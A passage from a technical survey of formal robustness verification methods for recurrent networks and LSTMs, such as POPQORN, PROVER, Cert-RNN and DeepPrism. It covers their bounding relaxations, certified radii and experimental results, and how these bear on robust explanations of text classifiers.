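| 8 | 2 (14 s) | 17 (11 s) | 9 (0.07 s) |

Star sets proved more cases than RnnVerify on the four larger networks, even though the property was stricter. Tran and colleagues report about 35% more proofs on these networks over all lengths, 1,672 compared with 1,241. But the RnnVerify results in their tables add up to 968, which would make the improvement over 70%. On the network with two layers of two units, star sets proved far fewer cases than RnnVerify, possibly because of the stricter property, RnnVerify's unexplained proofs, or both.

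For explanations, the result for eight units matters most, since larger recurrent layers are the usual case. The result for the network with two layers of four units is less encouraging, because the time rose from 0.07 seconds at five steps to 509 seconds at twenty. Full relaxation avoided this increase only by losing nine of the 21 proofs. More compact descriptions of the sets might help. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, whose yes-or-no variables let one object represent many separate pieces.

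### Conditions in temporal logic

The methods so far differ in how easily they accept conditions on individual steps. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, make such conditions the starting point. They write them in a temporal logic, a language with operators such as "at the next step" and "at every step from now on". A verification problem has the form

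$$(\varphi\,\{N\}\,\psi)_k,$$

modelled on the Hoare triples that computer scientists use to specify programs. It states that whenever an input sequence of length $k$ satisfies $\varphi$, the outputs of the network $N$ satisfy $\psi$. To free only the second word of a three-word text, $\varphi$ would be

$$x = x_1 \;\land\; \mathsf{X}(x \in B_2) \;\land\; \mathsf{X}\mathsf{X}(x = x_3),$$

where $x$ is the current input and $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step". The condition $\psi$ would be that the original label has the highest score at the end.

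Their tool, BPMC2, follows polyhedra through the unrolled computation, one layer and one time step at a time, instead of using an invariant. Each stage can increase the number of corners roughly quadratically, so the tool replaces complicated polyhedra with simpler ones that enclose them. If some outputs then appear to violate $\psi$, the tool works backwards from them to check whether any allowed input produces them.

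Some of Liang and colleagues' tests changed the input at one time step and left the others fixed, as an explanation query with one free word does. For a network that reads three steps of two numbers each, raising the first number at step 3 by up to 0.05 never changed the label. Lowering both numbers at that step by up to 0.1 could change it. For the second case, BPMC2 also reported that the property held for 99.3% of the outputs, which Liang and colleagues define as a share of the output region's volume. Because this is not a share of the inputs, it can't be compared with an anchor's precision.

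The networks were tiny and had random weights. The longest sequence had six steps, and its network had two hidden layers of six units. Queries on this network took 15 seconds on average, and simplifying the polyhedra cut a typical query from 14 seconds to just over one second. The experiments therefore show that the logic can express the right questions, but not that BPMC2 could answer them for a trained text classifier. BPMC2 and the published versions of RnnVerify and the star-set method support only ReLU activations. Jacoby et al. and Tran et al. both leave LSTMs to future work.

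## Carrying linear bounds through time with POPQORN

POPQORN has handled LSTMs since 2019. It encloses each nonlinear function between two linear ones and substitutes these backwards through the text, from the last word to the first. This bounds each label's score between two linear functions of the input, whose extremes follow from a formula. POPQORN does not split the network into cases or look for an invariant. The method is sound but incomplete and never returns a counterexample, so it can only return "proved" or "unknown".

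### From the score back to the words

Take a plain recurrent network that reads two words. Let $x_t$ be the original embedding of word $t$ and $x'_t$ an altered one. The vector that enters the activation at step $t$ is

$$y_t = W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x'_t + b, \qquad h_t = \sigma(y_t),$$

and the score of label $j$ is $s_j = w_j h_2 + b_j$, where $w_j$ contains the output layer's weights for that label.

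Suppose that each entry of $y_t$ lies in a known interval from $l$ to $u$. Over this interval, two lines enclose the activation:

$$\alpha^L v + \beta^L \;\le\; \sigma(v) \;\le\; \alpha^U v + \beta^U.$$

Every unit has its own pair of lines at every step. To bound $s_j$ from above, POPQORN uses the upper line for units with a positive weight in $w_j$ and the lower line for units with a negative weight, because a low value with a negative weight raises the score. Multiplying each weight by the slope of its line gives a row vector $\Lambda_2$, and the constants add up to a number $k_2$:

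$$s_j \;\le\; \Lambda_2 y_2 + k_2 \;=\; \Lambda_2 W_h h_1 + \Lambda_2 W_x x'_2 + \Lambda_2 b + k_2.$$

The second word now appears only in a linear term. The first hidden state appears with the weights $\Lambda_2 W_h$, just as $h_2$ appeared with the weights $w_j$, so the same replacement works again. It produces a vector $\Lambda_1$ and removes the last activation:

$$s_j \;\le\; a_1 x'_1 + a_2 x'_2 + k, \qquad a_t = \Lambda_t W_x,$$

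where $k$ collects all the constants, including the contribution of the initial state $h_0$.

It remains to maximize this function over the perturbation sets. If word $t$ may move by a distance of at most $\varepsilon_t$ in the $p$-norm, Hölder's inequality gives

$$\max_{\|x'_t - x_t\|_p \le \varepsilon_t} a_t x'_t \;=\; a_t x_t + \varepsilon_t \|a_t\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

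The $q$-norm is called the dual of the $p$-norm. For $p = \infty$, every coordinate may move by $\varepsilon_t$ in its worst direction, so the effects add up and $\|a_t\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. For $p = 1$, all the coordinates share one budget, and the worst choice spends it on the largest coefficient. For $p = 2$, the worst move is in the direction of $a_t$ itself. The final bound is

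$$s_j \;\le\; k + \sum_{t=1}^{2} \big( a_t x_t + \varepsilon_t \|a_t\|_q \big).$$

A lower bound follows by exchanging the two lines and subtracting the norm terms. Longer texts need one substitution per word.

The same procedure gives the intervals for $y_t$. Those for $y_1$ follow directly from the first word's perturbation set. For $y_2$, the procedure bounds each entry instead of the score, substituting back to the first word. If the intervals at every step come from a full substitution, a 50-word text needs 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 backward steps.

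The bounds prove the prediction when the lower bound on its score is above the upper bounds on all the other scores. This comparison loses some precision because the predicted class's lowest score and another class's highest score may occur at different inputs. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly, with $w_j - w_i$ as the output weights, would usually be tighter.

Ko and colleagues derive the formula with the same $\varepsilon$ at every step, but note that it also works when only some steps change. An explanation query sets $\varepsilon_t = 0$ for each fixed word, which removes that word's norm term. For a nearest-neighbour box, one would take $x_t$ as the centre of the box and replace $\varepsilon_t\|a_t\|_q$ with the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, each multiplied by half the box's width in the corresponding coordinate.

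### How the error builds up

The two lines around a ReLU can be chosen in several ways when its input interval contains zero. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, who build on POPQORN, use parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,v \;\le\; \max(0, v) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(v - l).$$

Consider the one-unit network $h_t = \max(0, h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with $h_0 = 0$ and every input between −0.2 and 0.4. At step 1, the number entering the ReLU is $x_1$ itself, so $l = -0.2$, $u = 0.4$ and the slope is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The lower line gives $h_1 \ge \tfrac{2}{3}x_1$, and therefore

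$$y_2 = h_1 + x_2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{2}{3}(-0.2) - 0.2 = -0.333.$$

But $h_1$ is never negative, so the true minimum of $y_2$ is −0.2. The error then affects the next step twice. The wider interval changes the lines, with a new slope of 0.8/1.133 = 0.706, and the bound of −0.333 itself passes through the lower line:

$$y_3 \;\ge\; 0.706 \times (-0.333) - 0.2 = -0.435.$$

| Time step | Slope of the parallel lines | Lower bound on $y_t$, parallel lines | Lower bound on $y_t$, flat lower line | True minimum |
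|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.706 | −0.333 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.734 | −0.435 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 0.822 | −0.868 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The upper bounds are exact with either choice and rise by 0.4 per step. In a network with many units, the loose lower bounds would also loosen the upper bounds wherever a weight is negative. Lin and Hong note that an early relaxation error does more harm than a late one because it passes through more recurrent steps before reaching the score. They reduce such errors by splitting intervals at zero.

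A flat lower line, $\max(0, v) \ge 0$, fixes this example. It gives $y_t \ge 0 - 0.2$ at every step, which is exact. Interval arithmetic, usually the weaker method, would also find −0.2. Minimizing the area between the lines would give the worse bound here, because at step 1 the parallel lines enclose an area of 0.08, while the flat line and the same upper line enclose 0.12.

However, the flat line ignores how the hidden state depends on the word that produced it. This matters when the same word also affects the score in the opposite direction. Suppose a score is $h_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1$, because the first word also acts through a second unit that stays positive. The score's true minimum is 0, at $x_1 = 0$. With the flat line, the bound is $-\tfrac{1}{2}x_1$, which can fall to −0.2. With the parallel line, the bound is $\tfrac{2}{3}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 = \tfrac{1}{6}x_1$, which can fall only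 to −0.033. If the score had to stay above −0.1 to keep the label, only the parallel line would prove that it does.

Since both lines are sound, a verifier could compute both bounds and keep the better one at each step, for about twice the work.

### Planes for the gates of an LSTM

The three products in an LSTM take two forms. The forget gate's product is $\sigma(v)\,z$, where $z$ is the old cell state, and the other two are $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$. Both are surfaces over two variables, so Ko and colleagues enclose them between planes:

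$$\alpha^L v + \beta^L z + \gamma^L \;\le\; \sigma(v)\,z \;\le\; \alpha^U v + \beta^U z + \gamma^U.$$

Two such planes always exist when $v$ and $z$ have known limits, because one can take the lowest and highest values of the product as horizontal planes. Tilted planes are usually much tighter. Suppose the input $v$ to a forget gate lies between −1 and 1, and the old cell state $z$ lies between 1 and 2. The product then ranges from 0.27 to 1.46, so horizontal planes would be 1.19 apart. The tilted planes

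$$0.35v + 0.5z - 0.12 \;\le\; \sigma(v)\,z \;\le\; 0.35v + 0.5z + 0.12$$

also hold over the whole rectangle and are only 0.24 apart. They also preserve the information that the product grows with both the gate and the old state.

The backward substitution then takes two stages per word. The first uses planes that bound the output gate's product to replace $h_t$ with a linear expression in the gate's input and the new cell state $c_t$. The second replaces $c_t$, which is a sum of two products, with a linear expression in the inputs to the other gates and the old cell state $c_{t-1}$, using two more planes per unit. The inputs to all four gates are linear in $x'_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, so the bound now depends on two vectors from the previous step, $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$, and the process repeats. Ko and colleagues also derive bounds for the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM without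 a separate cell state.

To find the best plane, POPQORN solves a constrained optimization problem by gradient descent, because there is no simple formula. A 64-unit LSTM with a 50-word text needs 19,200 planes for its 9,600 products. The planes depend on the limits of $v$ and $z$, which depend on the perturbation sets. Whenever another word becomes free, the tool therefore has to fit new planes from the first free word onwards.

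### Certified radii for digits

A certified radius is a perturbation size up to which the prediction is proved unchanged. POPQORN finds one by binary search. It starts with some $\varepsilon$, computes all the bounds, and increases $\varepsilon$ if they prove the prediction unchanged or decreases it if they don't. Each attempt requires new lines or planes. An explanation query needs only one attempt because its perturbation sets are given in advance.

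In their main experiment, Ko and colleagues cut images of handwritten digits into 4, 7 or 14 frames, which a network read one per step. They tested seven plain recurrent networks and five LSTMs, with 32 to 128 hidden units, and let every frame change at once. They compared the certified radii with results from an adapted Carlini–Wagner attack and from CLEVER. The attack finds changes to the image that alter the label, so the smallest such change can't be larger than the ones it finds. CLEVER estimates the size of that smallest change from how steeply the scores vary near the image, but the estimate isn't guaranteed.

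These are the average results for the networks with 32 units, as the largest change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Network | Frames | Certified by POPQORN | Estimated by CLEVER | Found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.083 | 0.256 |
| Plain | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.084 | 0.242 |
| Plain | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.093 | 0.289 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.077 | 0.255 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.092 | 0.264 |
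| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.122 | 0.315 |

The changes that the attack needed were about 13 times as large as the certified radius with 4 frames, and 32 to 35 times as large with 14 frames. The true limit lies between the certified radius and the size of those changes, and a stronger attack might have narrowed the gap. But the attacks did not get easier as the number of frames grew, while the certified radius fell by half or more, as one would expect if relaxation errors build up over time.

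The estimates were closer to the attacks, but they can be too high. When the size of a change was the sum over all the pixels in a frame, the plain network with 14 frames and 32 units had an average estimate of 1.93, but the attack succeeded with changes that averaged 1.63. An explanation search that relied on such estimates could free words that it should have kept fixed.

On a server with 16 GPUs, certifying 1,000 images took about 4 hours for LSTMs with 4 frames and a day for LSTMs with 14 frames, or 14 and 86 seconds per image using the whole server. The remaining experiments took about 10 hours on a single GPU.

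POPQORN was slower in later tests on text. In *Cert-RNN*, Du, Ji and colleagues compared it with their own verifier, which uses a different relaxation. On film reviews averaging 22 words, POPQORN took 22 hours for a plain network with 32 units. For LSTMs that classified text, it took more than 24 hours even for a single word, so they did not complete those tests. It is unclear from their table whether the times are for one example or for all 1,000 in a test, so it is hard to estimate how long one explanation query would take. They also write that POPQORN cannot handle changes to every frame at once, but Ko and colleagues used it to do this in their main experiment.

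Network size alone doesn't determine the certified radius. Ko and colleagues found that radii grew or stayed about the same as they added hidden units. But when Du and colleagues ran POPQORN on plain recurrent networks that read digits in four steps, changing the input at one step at a time, the average radius fell from 0.0168 with 32 units to 0.0034 with 64. Differences in the trained weights or in some of the data could explain the reversal.

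### The certified radius of a single word

POPQORN can change one step at a time instead of all at once, and find the largest radius it can certify for that step while the others stay fixed. For a text of $n$ words, a certified radius $r$ for word $i$ means that the other $n-1$ words form a robust explanation when word $i$ may move by up to $r$. The radii of all the words therefore certify $n$ robust explanations, but these are only partial, and each is only one word shorter than the text. The radii also suggest which words matter, since a word with a small radius can change only a little before the proof fails.

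Ko and colleagues first tried this on digits recorded as pen movements, where each step gives the displacement from the previous point. In a "1", the starting point had a fairly large radius. In a "4", the radii were small near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second, which strongly influence the digit's shape. Later points tended to have larger radii than earlier ones. Ko and colleagues attribute this to the data format, in which moving a point also moves every later point.

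Ko and colleagues then computed radii for an LSTM that sorts questions by the type of answer required. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location. These are two selected examples, which they present only as a sign of the method's potential.

Du and colleagues used Cert-RNN to compute a radius for every word in five comments that a 32-unit LSTM correctly classified as toxic. Each word had an embedding of 100 numbers, all of which could change by up to the radius.

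| Comment (shortened) | Three smallest radii | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| "this is a stupid idea" | stupid 0.0178, this 0.0183, idea 0.0183 | page 0.0564 |
| "you are an idiot" | idiot 0.0149, are 0.0173, you 0.0178 | to, attend, a 0.0305 |
| "hi, idiot, why are you" | idiot 0.0071, second comma 0.0085, first comma 0.0110 | out 0.0291 |
| "proof of the hypocrisy of wikipedia" | hypocrisy 0.0085, oh 0.0090, proof 0.0090 | here 0.0242 |
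| "you must be a real loser and mental infant" | loser 0.0081, mental 0.0081, must 0.0095 | block 0.0247 |

In each comment, the word with the smallest radius is one that a reader would also pick out. The rest of the ranking is less convincing. In the first comment, "this" has a radius only 3% larger than "stupid", and in the third, both commas rank above every word except "idiot". Du and colleagues chose the five comments as representative and had no labels for sensitive words to test the rankings against. They found no significant words in non-toxic comments.

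The radii also depend strongly on position. The largest in every comment belongs to one of the last four words. In the first comment, "junk" comes twelfth and has a radius of 0.0334, almost twice that of "this" at the start. Part of this pattern may come from the verifier rather than the network. In a 17-word comment, the verifier has to relax one step when only the last word is free, but all 17 when only the first word is free. The error from the extra relaxations can reduce the certified radius of an early word even if the network is no more sensitive to it than to a later one. Running an attack on each word separately would help distinguish the two causes, because a successful attack gives an upper limit on the true radius.

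The radii are also small in absolute terms. Du and colleagues gave words missing from their vocabulary random embeddings with coordinates between −0.1 and 0.1. A box that extends 0.0178 in each direction covers less than a fifth of that range in each coordinate, and another word's embedding would have to fall within the box in all 100. The box around "stupid" is therefore very unlikely to contain the embedding of any other word. These proofs cover small numerical disturbances, whereas the nearest-neighbour boxes of La Malfa and colleagues include at least some real substitutions.

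### Why the radii of single words do not combine

Fixing the words with small radii and declaring the others free does not work. The one-unit network shows why on the text "warm witty brilliant", whose embeddings are 1, 1 and 3. The label is positive when the final hidden state is at least 3.

If only "warm" changes, the label never changes. The first hidden state can't fall below 0, so the final state is at least 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. If only "brilliant" changes, its embedding can fall from 3 to 1 before the final state drops below 3, so its radius is 2. Lowering "warm" by 1 or "brilliant" by 2 is safe on its own, but making both changes gives (0, 1, 1), a counterexample from the greedy search, and the label becomes negative.

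For a linear classifier, two words could change together without flipping the label as long as the fractions of their radii that they used added up to no more than 1. This rule fails for the one-unit network. The radius of "warm" is unlimited, so a change of 1 uses none of it, and a change of 1.5 to "brilliant" uses three quarters of its radius. The sum is below 1, but the input (0, 1, 1.5) has a final state of 2.5, and the label is again negative. The change to "warm" could never flip the label by itself, but it reduces the margin left for changes to "brilliant".

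Repeated evidence causes a similar problem. Suppose the text is "brilliant brilliant", each word has embedding 3, and each embedding may change by up to 3. If only one embedding drops to 0, the final state is 3, so either word is safe to change alone, and single-word radii give no reason to fix either one. If both drop to 0, the final state is 0, so every robust explanation for these perturbation sets must contain at least one "brilliant".

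The loss can also be large in trained networks. On the pen-movement digits, Du and colleagues compared the smallest certified radius for changing any single step with the certified radius for changing all the steps together. For plain networks with 32 units, the average radius fell from 0.0157 to 0.0126 with two steps and from 0.0270 to 0.0127 with 14 steps. These drops measure how much the provably safe perturbation shrinks, which may differ from the change in the perturbation needed to alter the label.

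To check whether several words can be free at the same time, the verifier has to handle them jointly. POPQORN's formula already allows this, since any subset of the $\varepsilon_t$ can be positive. However, Ko and colleagues' three experiments free either one step or every step, while most queries in a search for a short explanation free some number in between.

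## Tighter bounds for LSTM gates with PROVER and Cert-RNN

POPQORN uses gradient descent to fit every bounding plane around an LSTM's gate products. This is slow, and any looseness in a plane carries over to the bounds for later words. Three later verifiers also bound the network with linear functions but find the planes in other ways. PROVER computes them by linear programming and then tunes them to the property it has to prove. Cert-RNN calculates them from formulas and tracks how values depend on one another. DeepPrism tries to make the volume between the two planes small.

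### A curved surface between two planes

Simple formulas give good upper and lower bounding lines for sigmoid and tanh, but the products $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ and $\sigma(x)\,y$ are harder to bound. If the gate's input $x$ is fixed, $\sigma(x)\,y$ is a straight line in $y$, but its slope changes with $x$, so the surface twists. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) show in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* that this surface is saddle-shaped everywhere, curving upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The surface $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ is saddle-shaped only in some regions, and no formula gives its best bounding planes. Finding the lower plane requires solving for six unknowns together: three coefficients, the two coordinates of the point where the plane touches the surface, and a multiplier for the constraint.

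A small example shows how a plane can give tighter bounds than an interval. Let $x$ and $y$ both range from 0 to 1, and write $s = \sigma(x)$ and $t = \tanh(y)$. At the centre of the box, where $x = y = 0.5$, $s$ is 0.622, $t$ is 0.462 and their product is 0.288. Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of $s$ (0.5 to 0.731) and $t$ (0 to 0.762), so it gives the same bounds on the product, 0 and 0.557, at every point of the box.

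For a planar bound, let $s_m = 0.616$ and $t_m = 0.381$ be the midpoints of the two intervals. Then

$$st = t_m s + s_m t - s_m t_m + (s - s_m)(t - t_m).$$

Only the last term is nonlinear. Since $s$ is within 0.116 of its midpoint and $t$ within 0.381 of its own, that term lies between −0.044 and 0.044. At the centre of the box, the other terms add up to 0.287, so the bounds on the product there are 0.243 and 0.331. Du and colleagues prove that no two parallel planes in $s$ and $t$ can enclose the product more closely.

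These planes are linear in the gate values, but the verifier needs bounds that are linear in $x$ and $y$. It must therefore also replace the sigmoid and tanh curves with lines, which widens the bounds at the centre to 0.190 and 0.331. Bounding the whole product in one step avoids some of this widening.

### Planes from sampled points

PROVER builds on DeepPoly, a verifier for feed-forward networks that substitutes linear bounds backwards much as POPQORN does. For each gate product it proceeds as follows:

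1. Back-substitution gives the intervals for $x$ and $y$.
2. PROVER draws 100 random points from the resulting rectangle. A linear program finds the lower plane that stays below the surface at all these points and has the smallest total distance to it.
3. The plane may still cross the surface between the points, so PROVER computes the largest violation and lowers the plane by that amount.
4. The same steps, with the directions reversed, give the upper plane.

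The third step, which does not rely on sampling, makes the method sound. The largest violation must occur at a corner of the rectangle, on an edge, or at an interior point where the plane and the surface have the same slopes. On the edges, the condition reduces to an equation of degree two at most. In the interior of $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, it reduces to one of degree four. The product $\sigma(x)\,y$ has no interior case because a saddle has no highest or lowest point. PROVER solves these equations, measures the gap at each solution and at the corners, and takes the worst gap.

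With more and more samples, the result approaches the plane with the smallest average distance to the surface. A plane's average height over a rectangle is its height at the centre, so this is the lower plane that is highest at the centre, or the upper plane that is lowest there. In the example, the best upper plane is about $0.112x + 0.460y + 0.008$, which gives 0.294 at the centre. The best lower plane gives 0.190, but it is not unique. Both

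$$0.38y \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.176x + 0.556y - 0.176$$

reach that height. The first is exact at the corner (0, 0), where the second is 0.176 too low. At (1, 1) the second is almost exact and the first is 0.177 too low. Which of them serves better depends on which corner the rest of the network makes dangerous, and the gate alone doesn't reveal that.

PROVER therefore has a second stage, which computes five candidates for each plane, one from samples across the whole rectangle and four from the triangles that its diagonals cut off. Every candidate must bound the surface over the whole rectangle. The final plane is a weighted average of the five, with positive weights that add up to 1. Any such average of sound planes is also sound. In the example, averaging the two lower planes equally gives $0.088x + 0.468y - 0.088$, which also stays below the surface.

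Gradient descent then adjusts the weights of all the gates together to raise the lower bound on the difference between the original label's score and another label's. If the bound becomes positive, PROVER has ruled out that label and moves on to the next. The search runs for at most 100 rounds, and the bound is sound wherever it stops. POPQORN instead fits each plane separately, without taking the final scores into account. Each alternative label needs its own search, so a classifier with 35 labels requires 34 searches and a sentiment classifier with two labels requires one.

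### PROVER's results on images, speech and motion

Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER with POPQORN on the same 32-unit LSTM, which reads images of digits in seven slices. They perturbed one slice at a time and used only ten images because POPQORN was so slow. PROVER certified larger perturbations for every slice, with or without the tuning. For the first slice, which passes through all seven steps, PROVER took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 with tuning, while POPQORN took 2,160.

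Further tests let every pixel change by up to 0.01. Each used 100 images that the network had classified correctly:

| Steps | Units per layer | Layers | Certified, single planes | Certified, tuned planes | Time, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 15 s |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29 s |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43 s |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52 s |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32 s |

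Tuning made little difference with one layer but a large difference with three. Ryou and colleagues suggest that more layers give the search more weights to adjust. Tuning helped much less with longer inputs. Going from four steps to seven cut the certified share from 91% to 63%, and even a short review has several times more words than seven.

Ryou and colleagues focused mainly on speech. Their first classifier recognised spoken digits with two layers of 32 units and an average of 14.7 steps. They measured noise in decibels relative to the loudest point of the recording, so −80 dB allows changes of up to one ten-thousandth of that peak. With single planes, PROVER certified 86% of 100 recordings at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB. At −70 dB, tuning doubled the number certified. A second classifier, with two layers of 50 units, distinguished 35 spoken words. For this classifier, the tuned version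 of PROVER certified 75% of recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB.

Before a recording reaches the LSTM, the system squares its values and takes logarithms. PROVER bounds these operations with lines too. When Ryou and colleagues replaced the lines with intervals, the certified share at −80 dB fell from 70% to 20%. The LSTM and its planes were the same in both tests, so the drop comes entirely from the intervals not tracking how the network's inputs depend on the recording.

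The largest network classified motion-sensor data and had four layers of 256 units. It ran faster than the speech classifiers because it had only six labels. Ryou and colleagues did not test PROVER on text.

### Shared noise terms in Cert-RNN

Cert-RNN carries the set of possible values forwards through the network as a zonotope. It writes each number as a centre plus multiples of noise terms,

$$z = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\epsilon_1 + \dots + \alpha_N\epsilon_N, \qquad -1 \le \epsilon_i \le 1,$$

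and different numbers can share the same terms. If one value is $1 + \epsilon_1$ and another is $2 - \epsilon_1$, their sum is exactly 3, whereas interval arithmetic gives a range from 1 to 5. Weighted sums keep all this information. When a value passes through a nonlinear function, Cert-RNN encloses the function between two parallel planes, continues with the plane halfway between them, and adds a new noise term that covers half the gap.

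The staged bound from the example requires three new noise terms, one each for the sigmoid, the tanh and their product. Du and colleagues built this version as a baseline. The full Cert-RNN bounds $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ directly, with one new term and separate formulas for nine cases that depend on the signs of $x$ and $y$. In their tests on a 32-unit LSTM that reads an image in one step, the direct version certified a radius of 0.0187, compared with 0.0132 for the staged version, but took three times as long.

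The formula for positive $x$ and $y$ has a problem, however. It makes the upper plane tangent to the surface, on the assumption that the surface is concave. In the example box, the surface is a saddle at the point of contact, near $x = 0.14$ and $y = 0.37$, and the plane cuts through it. At the centre of the box, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.282, although the product is 0.288. Raising the plane by 0.022 makes it sound. With this correction, the bounds at the centre of the box compare as follows:

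| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Parallel planes in three stages | 0.190 | 0.331 | 0.141 |
| Parallel planes in one stage, corrected | 0.190 | 0.304 | 0.114 |
| Best separate planes | 0.190 | 0.294 | 0.103 |

Parallel planes are slightly wider because the upper plane has to have the same slopes as the lower one.

The published examples contain other slips. Du and colleagues illustrate Cert-RNN with a plain network of two units and report that the second label's score lies between 0.988 and 1.370. The score for the unperturbed input is $\tanh(3) + 1 = 1.995$, which is outside that range because the calculation leaves out the midpoint between the two lines. In Ryou and colleagues' example, the lower plane is above the surface at one corner (−0.337 compared with −0.394), which PROVER's own correction step should have fixed.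 These mistakes may be in the papers and not in the programs. But a robust explanation depends on the planes being correct, so it would be worth sampling points from each rectangle and checking that the planes enclose the surface there.

### Cert-RNN's results on digits and text

Du and colleagues ran Cert-RNN and POPQORN on the same networks, with the same 1,000 examples and one step free at a time. The following results are for 32-unit LSTMs that read digits recorded as pen movements:

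| Steps | Radius, POPQORN | Radius, Cert-RNN | Time, POPQORN | Time, Cert-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 47 min | 2.7 min |
| 2 | 0.0147 | 0.0176 | 150 min | 8.4 min |
| 4 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 552 min | 29 min |
| 7 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1,523 min | 91 min |

Cert-RNN's main benefit over POPQORN for LSTMs is speed. It was 17 to 19 times faster at every length, but its advantage in precision had almost disappeared by four steps.

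On plain recurrent networks, by contrast, Cert-RNN's radii were 1.3 to 1.9 times as large as POPQORN's, even at 14 steps, but Cert-RNN ran more slowly. Du and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to POPQORN's parallel implementation. With two steps and 32 units, Cert-RNN certified about 75% of the examples at a perturbation of 0.01, and POPQORN certified about 25%.

The Cert-RNN paper also tests three text tasks: film reviews, toxic comments and malicious web addresses. The network reads the addresses one character at a time. On plain recurrent networks with 32 units, Cert-RNN certified radii 1.3 to 2.3 times as large as POPQORN's and was 12 to 33 times faster. On LSTMs of the same size, only Cert-RNN finished. Its average radius for the most sensitive word was 0.0080 on film reviews and 0.0117 on toxic comments, the task used for the word rankings discussed earlier.

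The film reviews took 41 hours. Cert-RNN finds each word's radius with 12 checks, so a 22-word review needs 264 checks. If the 41 hours cover all 1,000 reviews, each check takes about 0.6 seconds. If they are the average for a single review, each check takes more than nine minutes. A greedy explanation search would take seconds in the first case and several hours in the second.

Training can enlarge the radii as well. When Du and colleagues trained plain networks to keep Cert-RNN's bounds tight, the average radius for malicious addresses doubled from 0.0361 to 0.0730, and accuracy fell from 94% to 91%. On film reviews, the radius rose only from 0.0207 to 0.0224.

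### The truncated prism

PROVER solves for its upper and lower planes separately. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* that this ignores the relationship between the planes. Their verifier, DeepPrism, considers the solid between the two planes over the rectangle. The solid's volume is the rectangle's area times the distance between the planes at its centre, and DeepPrism minimizes this distance with a single linear program.

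Solving for both planes together doesn't in itself make them tighter. The distance is the upper plane's height minus the lower plane's, and neither plane appears in the other's constraints, so the best pair is the same as if the program had found each plane separately. Two other changes in DeepPrism can make a difference. It uses the height at the centre, whereas PROVER uses an average over random points, and it adds a term to the objective, related to the solid's surface area, that favours flatter planes.

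In the example box, this second quantity can decide between the two tied lower planes. Lin and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their introduction, it is the highest point of the upper plane minus the lowest point of the lower plane. This version favours $0.38y$, which never falls below 0 in the box, over the other candidate, which falls to −0.176. Their final formula instead adds up how far each plane's corners are from its centre. With their reported weights of 0.674 for height and 0.326 for flatness, the best lower plane for this box would be horizontal at 0, which is no better than an interval. DeepPrism's results would be hard to explain if it used this formula, so the program may use the first version or scale the two quantities differently.

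Lin and colleagues compared DeepPrism with PROVER and with RNN-Guard, a zonotope verifier from 2023, on the same LSTMs and the same perturbations. These are the results for 100 images of digits, with every pixel free to change by up to 0.012 and a single pair of planes per product:

| Steps | Units per layer | Layers | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40% (5.8 s) | 45% (1.5 s) | 83% (1.8 s) |
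| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20% (17.7 s) | 25% (4.6 s) | 59% (5.3 s) |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62% (22.8 s) | 86% (5.5 s) | 93% (6.2 s) |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7% (10.9 s) | 14% (2.7 s) | 53% (3.0 s) |

DeepPrism's improvement over PROVER is large for the smaller networks, but PROVER ran here without its tuning stage. When both tools tuned a combination of several planes, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between them. On speech, DeepPrism was only slightly ahead even with single planes, for example 88% to PROVER's 86% for spoken digits at −90 dB.

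How finely the tool divides the rectangle when it generates candidate planes mattered more. PROVER uses four triangles. Lin and colleagues also tried grids of up to 16 smaller rectangles. These are their results for film reviews, where every coordinate of every word's embedding could change:

| Largest change | PROVER, single planes | DeepPrism, single planes | DeepPrism, 4 triangles | DeepPrism, 16 rectangles |
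|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77% (22 s) | 84% (23 s) | 94% (96 s) | 95% (223 s) |
| 0.07 | 48% (23 s) | 59% (23 s) | 71% (99 s) | 88% (233 s) |
| 0.09 | 27% (25 s) | 28% (25 s) | 56% (102 s) | 69% (253 s) |
| 0.11 | 11% (22 s) | 16% (23 s) | 30% (112 s) | 54% (273 s) |

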